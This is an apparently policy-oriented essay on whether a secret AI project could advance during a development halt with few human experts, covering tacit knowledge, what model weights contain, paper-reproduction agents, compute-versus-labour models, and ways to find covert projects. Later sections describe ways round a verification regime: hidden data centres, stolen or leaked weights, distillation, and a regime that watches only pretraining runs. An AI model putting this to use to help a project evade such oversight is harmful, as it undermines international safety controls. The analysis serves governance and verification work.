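High pay doesn't prove that a researcher is irreplaceable. Suppose someone directs $1 billion of compute and gets 10 percent more out of it than the next-best candidate would. That person is worth $100 million more to the company, even though the next-best candidate would do the job nearly as well. For a secret project with a hundredth of the compute, the same difference in skill would be worth $1 million. Companies also pay researchers partly for secrets they know, or to keep rivals from hiring them.

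Startups founded by people who left established companies are better evidence. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of the leading developers within a few years. Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion before releasing a product. Investors evidently thought the founders had taken something valuable with them. But these founders could also buy chips and hire more experts, so their success doesn't show how much they could have done with skill alone.

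Lawsuits over trade secrets tend to concern files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before leaving to join OpenAI. American law usually lets employees take their general skill and experience to a new job, so a company has a stronger case when it can point to a document. These suits show that companies consider their documents valuable, but not how much of the value is in the documents and how much is in people.

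### How fast algorithmic secrets spread

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also said that results improved with more training and more time to think. It hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish the details of its method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable results. It published the model's weights, along with a description of its method and of two approaches that had failed.

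Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Other insights, such as a subtle training trick, leave no visible trace in a finished model. Some insights give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

Buck Shlegeris argues in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that AI companies have little secret knowledge about algorithms. His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though open-weight developers have less compute and worse data. Scher similarly estimates that the knowledge available from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Shlegeris is judging the companies from outside. Open-weight developers also keep some things secret, such as their training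 data mix, though he doubts that this secrecy matters much.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) supports the same conclusion for the best models. It describes a statistical analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, which separated the effects of compute, methods shared across the field and company-specific advantages. Scale alone explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Away from the frontier, proprietary techniques and better algorithms mattered considerably more. A secret project with few chips would be away from the frontier, so it would depend more on technique than OpenAI or Google does. The analysis also included only finished, released models, so skills that every successful team has would not show up as an advantage, even if they were necessary.

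The same limitation applies to R1. DeepSeek had expert staff who had already trained V3, a large and capable model, so a hint about what had worked was enough for them to find the rest. Similarly, with the TEA laser, the British defence laboratory that Collins called Grimbledon was at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the device, while less experienced university groups needed visits to build one at all. If an expert team can match an unpublished method in four months, secrecy gives weak protection against other expert teams, but it doesn't follow that a group without experts could do the same.

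### What a trained model contains

A frontier model has been trained on much of the published literature on machine learning and a great deal of public code, so it can supply much of the background that a new researcher spends years acquiring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's weights also reveal some of the methods used to build it. Anyone who has the weights can see how many layers the network has and how they connect, but can't tell from them the order of the training data or why the developer abandoned an earlier design.

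A model might also have learned from its developer's internal code, documents and experiment records. Developers seldom disclose whether they train on these. Training on them would make a model more useful to the developer's own staff, but might also let customers extract company secrets. Much of Claude's usefulness inside Anthropic comes from being able to read the company's code and run jobs on its cluster while it works. Someone who stole only the weights would not get this access.

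Records of researchers' decisions could also help a model acquire know-how that the researchers never put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer the knowledge behind experts' decisions from records of their behaviour, write it down, and help pass it on to novices. An AI company's logs record thousands of decisions about which runs to stop, restart or enlarge, and their results. If the approach works on such logs, a company could turn much of its researchers' tacit knowledge into text or training data.

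Even without such records, a capable model can rediscover some methods by experiment. In Anthropic's training-code test, Claude found its speedups by trial and error. A group could use this ability to uncover secrets that a small experiment could reveal.

Several things are missing from the weights:

- **Recent methods.** A model can't have learned about work done after its training data ended. That probably includes much of its own recipe, since the developer makes many of the decisions about a model after collecting the text it learns from.
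- **Failed runs.** Papers rarely describe them, and company logs hold most of the detail.
- **Private data.** This includes the practice tasks with automatic scoring that developers use for reinforcement learning. Scher lists good ones among the things that a regime might try to keep from spreading.
- **Surrounding software.** A frontier developer has programs that spread training across thousands of chips, detect faults, restart jobs and test the results.

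The software may be the easiest of these to replace, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. A model without the developer's logs would have to repeat some of the failures to learn about them.

### Agents that reproduce published work

Tests of how well agents reproduce papers help show what code adds to a written description. An agent taking CORE-Bench has each paper's original code and data, so it is in much the same position as a group that has stolen a working codebase.

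OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, gave agents less to work with. They had to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch without seeing the original code, and were graded on 8,316 smaller requirements. The best agent scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41 percent after 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for o1. The models tested are now far out of date, but the human result is still informative. Trained people with only the paper got less than halfway in two days, although some would no doubt have got further with more time.

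In *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tried to recover the missing details directly. They borrowed from Collins a division of tacit knowledge into three kinds and defined each by what an agent needs in order to work it out:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What the agent needs besides the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | A component reused from earlier work without explanation | The papers it cites, with their code |
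| Somatic | Whether a training log looks right | The results of running its own attempt |
| Collective | A field's usual way of preparing data | Many related papers, with their code and test runs |

The PaperRepro agent first compares the target paper with the papers it cites, then decides which parts of their code to reuse or adapt and what to write from scratch. It runs the resulting code and uses the errors and results to fix it. It also reproduces groups of related papers, identifies the practices they share, and applies them to the target. On 40 recent papers, the performance of its code differed from that of the original code by 10.04 percent on average, a 24.68 percent improvement on the strongest earlier system.

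This is good evidence that much of what papers leave out is recoverable. But the definition that Li and colleagues use favours that result. They write R₀ for the paper alone and R₃ for the full set of resources, and they define tacit knowledge as

K = {φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ},

where φ is a decision needed to reproduce the work and R ⊢ φ means that the agent can determine it from R. Anything the agent can't recover even from R₃ falls outside the definition, so it doesn't count as tacit knowledge at all. Some of the remaining 10 percent may be of this sort.

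PaperRepro could also learn from the public code of related papers. An unpublished frontier method might have no related public code, and the unwritten practices for very large training runs are known mostly inside a few companies. The agent could also run its code, read the errors and try again. A group trying to reproduce a frontier training run could do this cheaply only for faults that also appear in smaller runs.

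### What could stand in for a team

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stealing a model's weights, which lets a thief use that model at once, with stealing an algorithmic insight, which can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The insight helps only if the thief has the compute, data and engineering talent to apply it. A model capable of AI R&D would weaken this contrast, because its weights would supply much of that talent. A group that stole both the weights and the insight could have the method and a model able to carry it out.

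No published experiment has tested how far a group of novices could get with a frontier developer's files. The evidence on reproduction and on the content of weights suggests roughly the following, assuming the group has enough chips.

| What the group holds | What it could probably do | What it would still have to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Capable weights and the public literature | Rebuild published methods and adapt the model it has | Unpublished methods, and how methods behave at large scale |
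| The same, plus training code and settings | Repeat the developer's recipe on similar chips | How to change the recipe safely |
| The same, plus private data and scored practice tasks | Train a model of similar quality | Which improvements to try next |
| The same, plus full experiment records | Continue research from where the developer stopped | Answers to problems the developer had never met |

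Weights, code and experiment records would matter most. The weights supply labour and general knowledge, and the code preserves thousands of settings that people might not think to explain. The records show which ideas have already failed. A capable model could write substitutes for some of the missing data and practice tasks. It could also rebuild a missing codebase, though it would probably repeat mistakes that the developer had fixed years before.

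Files alone would not yet replace a frontier team. Current models interpret noisy results less reliably than experts and have shown little ability to set a research agenda, so a group with all of a developer's files would be much better at repeating the developer's work than at improving on it. Adding even one experienced person might make a large difference, especially someone who had seen large training runs fail. As models' research judgement improves, that person will become less valuable, and the experiment records will become more useful because models will be able to draw the right lessons from them.

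### What happens to know-how during a long halt

The halt in MIRI's draft agreement might last decades, during which researchers would retire, forget details and take up other work. Nuclear disarmament offers a precedent for planning around this loss of know-how. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling a weapons programme's materials and institutions.

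A halt on AI development would probably erode skill more slowly than a complete end to weapons design would. Companies could keep running existing models, and some controlled research would continue under monitoring. Engineers would therefore keep practising many of the relevant skills, though nobody could lawfully practise very large training runs.

AI is already changing what researchers practise. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are only two remarks from one company, and people who stop writing code may get better at directing and reviewing it. But one of the researchers Owen interviewed thought that understanding a new experiment required writing its code. If he is right, companies that automate this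 work may gradually lose some of the human skill that controls on researchers are meant to contain.

Know-how stored in model weights doesn't fade over time. One person can keep a copy of the weights on a cheap drive and check years later that it is intact. Using it would still require compatible chips and software. The draft agreement's restrictions on research into better AI chips would help old models stay compatible with new hardware, and a model that can write code could help adapt the software it runs on.

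A halt would also keep an old model from becoming outdated. Normally, a model's information about AI research is out of date within months. If a halt succeeded, little new research would appear. A model trained just before the halt would still contain most of the field's knowledge twenty years later, when many of the human experts would have retired.

The effect of a long halt on know-how therefore depends on when it starts. If it starts before anyone has trained a model that can do AI R&D, restarting frontier development should get harder as experienced people leave the field, even if papers and code survive. If such a model already exists, anyone who keeps a copy of its weights, along with the code and records, can still have much of the experts' know-how after they leave.

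## When AI does the research, is computing power the limit?

A group that has copied a capable model, with its developer's code and records, already has much of the know-how it needs. But it also needs chips to run experiments. If useful experiments require large clusters, the group will achieve little with a small one, and a government that controls the large clusters can worry less about everyone else. If small experiments are enough, a group with few chips could be dangerous, and chip controls would have to cover much smaller clusters.

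The answer also affects what controls on researchers can achieve. If a shortage of chips limits research, extra researchers help little, whether they are people or copies of a model, so keeping experts out of small projects would prevent little. If labour can make up for missing chips, a copied model could give a small project the equivalent of a large expert staff, and monitoring human experts wouldn't stop it.

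### Replacing chips with researchers

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, L is research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and a sets the weight of labour relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of either limits output. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it equals 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1 − a).

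Suppose labour and compute have equal weight (a = 0.5), and a project starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. A model then multiplies the project's research labour by a hundred, while its compute for experiments stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output becomes 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output becomes (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or 30.25. The last column of the table shows a project with the same hundredfold increase in labour but only a hundredth of the compute.

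| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour and a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | About 30 | About 26 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output in this example cannot exceed 2, however many researchers the project adds. Experiments limit output here in the same way that human work AI can't speed up limits it in Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of 2, the project with a hundredth of the compute loses very little output.

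The example leaves out the chips needed to run AI researchers. The model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the final model as separate possible bottlenecks. A company that employs people can add staff without taking chips away from experiments, but a small group whose researchers are copies of a model has to divide its cluster between researchers and experiments.

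Suppose a cluster could supply 100 units of labour if it only ran AI researchers, or one unit of experimental compute if it only ran experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, the best split gives the AI researchers about 9 percent of the chips, and output is 1.65. If the AI researchers then needed only a hundredth of the computing power to run, output would rise only to 1.96, because experimental compute would still limit it. At an elasticity of 1, the best split gives them half the chips, and output is 5. At an elasticity of 2, they get 99 percent of the chips, and output is about 25.

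In this production function, doubling both inputs doubles output. So if chips supply all the labour, a cluster with a hundredth of a larger cluster's chips, running the same model, does a hundredth of the research, whatever the elasticity. But a high elasticity lets the small cluster achieve far more than it could have with a handful of human researchers, which is the comparison that matters for controls on people.

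### Estimates from company spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. They used 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the percentage change in compute per researcher for each 1 percent change in that relative price.

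They made the calculation in two ways, which gave opposite answers.

| What counts as the compute input | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | Labour and compute are strong substitutes |
| Number of experiments near the size of a frontier model | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0 | Labour is of almost no use without more experiments |

The difference comes from the growing size of frontier models. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But an experiment at close to frontier size needed more compute each year, and its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't replace large experiments with researchers.

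Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed the answer completely. The data for the second have a serious weakness. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number was the input they wanted to study.

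Neither estimate is strong enough to support a policy. Both also come from years when people are assumed to have done all the research. Even a good estimate from that period might not hold for a project with a hundred times as much labour per chip as any company has ever had.

Their model is still useful for thinking about a small project. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

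where A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant and F is the production function above. The exponent φ captures whether progress makes the next idea easier or harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who work at the same time duplicating one another's efforts. If λ is 0.5, a cluster that does a hundredth of the research makes progress a tenth as fast. Under a halt, that project wouldn't be racing anyone. It would need about ten years for what a company used to do in one.

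Whitfill and Wu examined when AI research could become explosive on a fixed stock of chips, with better algorithms supplying more AI labour, which finds still better algorithms. If the elasticity is above 1, this happens when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If it is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1. They find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion. Neither condition depends on the number of chips, so in the model a small cluster would eventually take off under the same conditions as a large one, though it would start more slowly.

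The second version of the model also measures experiments relative to the size of the planned training run, so a group planning to train a small AI model can run as many full-size tests as a large company planning to train a huge one. The group's small cluster would still prevent it from learning how methods behave in models too large for it to train. The danger it could pose would then depend on how capable a small model can be.

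Much also depends on how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a project can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, which in effect assumes that AI systems extrapolate no better than people. The TasteVal results suggest that models may already use computing power more efficiently in some settings, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human expert. But those tasks did not require extrapolating to larger models. When Anthropic's agents solved a small version of a safety problem, their solution did not transfer cleanly to production models.

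### The cost of past discoveries

Another way to judge how many chips research needs is to add up what successful research has used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which predates *The Closing Window*, catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, the paper estimates the total operations in the original experiments and the capacity of the hardware that ran them.

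Many of the totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A single H100 at full speed could repeat them all in about eleven hours. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

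Operations and hardware capacity can limit research separately. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A group with eight chips and plenty of time could repeat the transformer experiments but would struggle to develop a method for coordinating thousands of chips, though it might not need one without a cluster that large.

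The totals cover only experiments that appeared in a successful paper. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work the paper built on, and most of the later testing at larger scale. Barnett therefore calls them a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The discoveries might have required less, because researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

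Counting failed attempts probably wouldn't by itself reverse the finding for the innovations that needed the least compute. Even if the transformer team's unpublished attempts took a hundred times as much compute as the published ones, eight H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could still do the work in about two weeks. The missing tests at scale are a bigger problem. Each innovation is in the catalogue because a well-resourced developer used it in a large model, which showed that it worked at scale. A small project with a new idea wouldn't have that evidence.

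Experiments are also using more compute. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips alone don't explain the increase. If operations and hardware capacity kept growing at these rates until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, as much compute as the largest single training run that MIRI's draft agreement would allow. Caps at about that level might then slow progress.

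However, the trend may partly reflect the companies' acquisition of far more chips over this period, since researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to. The catalogue also excludes secret methods and everything after pretraining. Barnett's evidence is therefore good evidence that people have made important discoveries with few chips, but weaker evidence that somebody could make the next ones the same way.

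### Benefits that appear only at scale

A group can discover a method with little compute and still need a large training run to benefit much from it. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training older and newer kinds of network at a range of small sizes, up to about 29 million weights. The older LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute levels gives a gap of about 350-fold.

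Most other changes each gave less than a twofold improvement at any size, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains from the changes tested, including the move from the LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. A small project that combined many published tricks would therefore gain less than their individual results suggest.

This finding is compatible with Barnett's. Discovering the transformer took very little compute, and even small experiments showed that it was better. Its largest benefits went to developers who later trained it with far more compute. On these figures, a compute cap would not have prevented the discovery but would have greatly reduced its value.

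Small experiments can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out how a developer should divide a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They favoured bigger models too strongly, in part because they had tested small models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two teams' rules were about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, and differed much in efficiency only in larger runs.

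For these reasons, Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hold back the discovery of better methods as well as their use. The strength of this conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest networks were thousands of times smaller than current frontier models, and a modest error in the measured trend would change the 350-fold figure substantially. They ran no experiments on data, and their study ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

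The omission of data may matter most for small projects. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains are about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than the threefold annual trend across the field, but still fast for models that one H100 could train within hours.

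Gundlach and colleagues judged from other published work that better datasets gave at most a threefold gain. The two results use different measures, since Patel and Han scored models on test questions rather than on predicting text. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. If so, a small project benefits less than a large one from new network designs but more from selecting data carefully. Data selection also suits automation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that an agent can train the same small model on two versions of a dataset and keep the version that works better.

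### Davidson's reply

One argument against explosive progress in AI software is that the gains from new methods depend on scale. Developers found their best methods while enormously increasing the compute used in training, so those methods look better than they would have if compute had stayed fixed. In a software-only explosion, the number of chips would stay roughly constant, so new methods might bring much smaller gains.

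Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms make an explosion less likely but argues that the effect is small. Forecasters often divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs and predict an explosion if the ratio is high enough. Davidson argues that how much scale dependence distorts this ratio depends on how long a company waits, while its compute grows, before it measures the efficiency gain.

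He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the new methods are really 2.5 times as efficient at fixed compute. The first figure is too high, but not by enough to change most forecasts. The result would be much more misleading if the company measured over many years while its compute grew a thousandfold.

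Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the comparison. His argument is reasonable for a company that stops adding to an already large cluster. It is much weaker for somebody with a small cluster, who has far less compute than the companies used to develop their methods.

Mixture-of-experts is a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. In another invented example, Davidson supposes that it improves efficiency fourfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP. A company that stayed at 10^25 would keep the whole benefit, while a group that copied the method but had only enough computing power for 10^20 would get almost none of it.

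### Faster progress at OpenAI in 2026

Davidson and his critics lack good measurements, so the record OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 attracted a lot of attention. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026). He wants developers to base shared safety limits on this measure.

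Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the text, the tester records the probability the model gave to that token coming next. The loss is the negative of the average natural logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and at about 0.76 OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

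Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

AI assistance may be part of the reason. According to 虎嗅网, researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra told OpenAI that one key insight came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and that another idea worked only after Codex suggested changes. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46 percent.

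People outside OpenAI have offered explanations that give AI a smaller role. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then trained several larger models in quick succession on chips it had previously been unable to use well. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but the dates are consistent with it.

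The record doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because it includes when OpenAI released each model but not how much compute went into it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text to test on.

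The sevenfold figure also doesn't mean that models' capabilities improved seven times as fast. Two broad indices of AI capability show no such acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Using benchmarks, METR estimated an acceleration of about twofold for Anthropic.

Pachocki expects that AI could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. Finding a proof also takes computing power, but a computer can check the finished proof without running an experiment, while a new training method has to be tested in a training run. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that models were already intelligent enough to automate all AI research but still lacked know-how, engineering pipelines and experiments.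 If he is right that models are intelligent enough, experiments become more likely to be what limits research.

### What carries over to a small cluster

Even if AI labour did cause most of OpenAI's acceleration, a small project could not expect the same improvement, because OpenAI has far more compute for each researcher. In the production function, an elasticity of 0.5 means that compute and labour are poor substitutes. At that elasticity, doubling labour raises output by 98 percent in a company with 100 units of compute and one unit of labour. In a project with one unit of compute and 100 units of AI labour, it raises output by only 0.5 percent.

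Rapid progress in a company with many chips therefore shows that labour was scarce there, but not that labour can replace chips elsewhere. A better test would be whether a team with a small, fixed cluster also speeds up when it gets better models. Models have improved quickly on TasteVal, which comes closest to such a test, but its experiments were short and produced no new methods.

A small project that starts with a copied model also has an advantage that the production function leaves out, because it gets the result of a very large training run without having to do the run itself. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than many people had assumed, but a thousand H100s running at 40 percent of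 full speed would still need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations.

The project could then try to improve the model without repeating the pretraining. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains this way. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage. A regime that monitored only large pretraining runs could therefore miss a substantial improvement.

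Later training also takes chips, because the model has to attempt a great many problems, and companies now spend much more on this stage than they did when it was new. Barnett observed in 2025 that it generally used much less compute than pretraining, but warned that this might not last. Nobody has published a catalogue of how much compute it took to develop innovations in reinforcement learning, so the best evidence on discoveries that needed little compute comes from pretraining, which a project with a copied model could skip.

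A shortage of chips is most likely to stop a group that wants to train a better base model than any it can copy. That group needs large runs to benefit fully from the best methods, and tests at close to frontier scale to find new ones. The limit is weaker for a group that adapts a copied model, selects better data or looks for a faster way to run the models it already has. Small experiments are often informative in that work, AI labour can reduce the chip time needed, and a project that nobody discovers can run its chips for years.

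## What would a secret project need, and how could it be found, with few people?

Whether anyone finds a secret project depends on who runs it and how many people know about it. Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a covert programme with tight security and hidden data centres, which he compares to a secret Manhattan Project. An established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although such organisations generally obey the law and the authorities know where they are. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might also continue their work, some of them for ideological reasons. He expects them to progress slowly or through some new approach to AI, if at all.

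As long as people do the research, a secret state programme needs a large team of experts. Scher and colleagues count between 168 and 199 contributors on the papers for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, three Chinese open-weight models. A project could do without some of them, but it would still have to recruit from a pool that other governments are watching. Once models can do the research, the state can skip most of that recruitment, but it still needs people to build, power, guard and run a data centre.

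An established company already has experts, chips and model weights, and under the draft agreement it could keep running its existing models. Automation therefore changes little about what it needs for a secret project, but fewer employees have to know about it. Forbidden research that once took a team might take two or three people with access to a good model.

Rogue researchers gain the most from automated AI research. They now lack both chips and the rare skills of a frontier team, but a copied model could supply much of the skill.

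| Violator | Needs when people do the research | Needs when models do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Covert state programme | Dozens or hundreds of experts, chips, a data centre and its staff | Weights, chips, a data centre and its staff |
| Established company | A team willing to break the law, and chips free of monitoring | A few willing people, and chips free of monitoring |
| Rogue researchers | Rare skills, chips and a lot of time | Weights, chips and money |

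### What "only compute is needed" leaves out

Scher claims that "only compute is needed" once models are good enough at research. He is discussing secret data centres, which he considers the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. A hidden data centre could run both the experiments and the models that think up ideas and write the code. Investigators can now look for either experts or chips, but once models can do this work, they would have only chips to look for.

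The phrase leaves out some of what a project must have. Besides the weights of a capable model, a project needs data for any further training, and it needs money. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, a thousand would cost about $31 million, excluding a building and electricity.

A person must also decide what the project is for, buy the equipment, replace parts that fail and judge whether the results are good enough to build on.

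But a group can get all of these things without hiring anyone from the small pool of frontier researchers. The director could be an army officer or a wealthy programmer who is not on any register of AI experts. Scher's claim is wrong about what a project needs, but it could still be right about the expert pool if models learn both to carry out research and to judge it.

### How weights reach outsiders

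The easiest way to get a model's weights is to download them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long outsiders have to wait for open weights that match a closed model. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

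Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. For cybersecurity skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

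None of these tests measured skill at AI research. If downloadable models catch up in that skill about as quickly, outsiders could download a model capable of AI R&D roughly three to seven months after a company first offered one to the public, unless governments or developers had stopped open releases by then. Raschka says companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the best downloadable model may be further behind the best existing one than his figures show.

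A state might be able to steal the weights instead of waiting. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, and an employee with the right access could copy the weights or help someone else copy them. Theft may also become easier for weaker groups. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The result suggests that expert attackers, like expert researchers, may become less necessary, although attacking a browser is much easier than taking a terabyte of weights from a guarded data centre.

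Outsiders can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and say this made development much quicker and cheaper. The imitator still needs its own model to train, and that model can learn only from what is in the other model's outputs.

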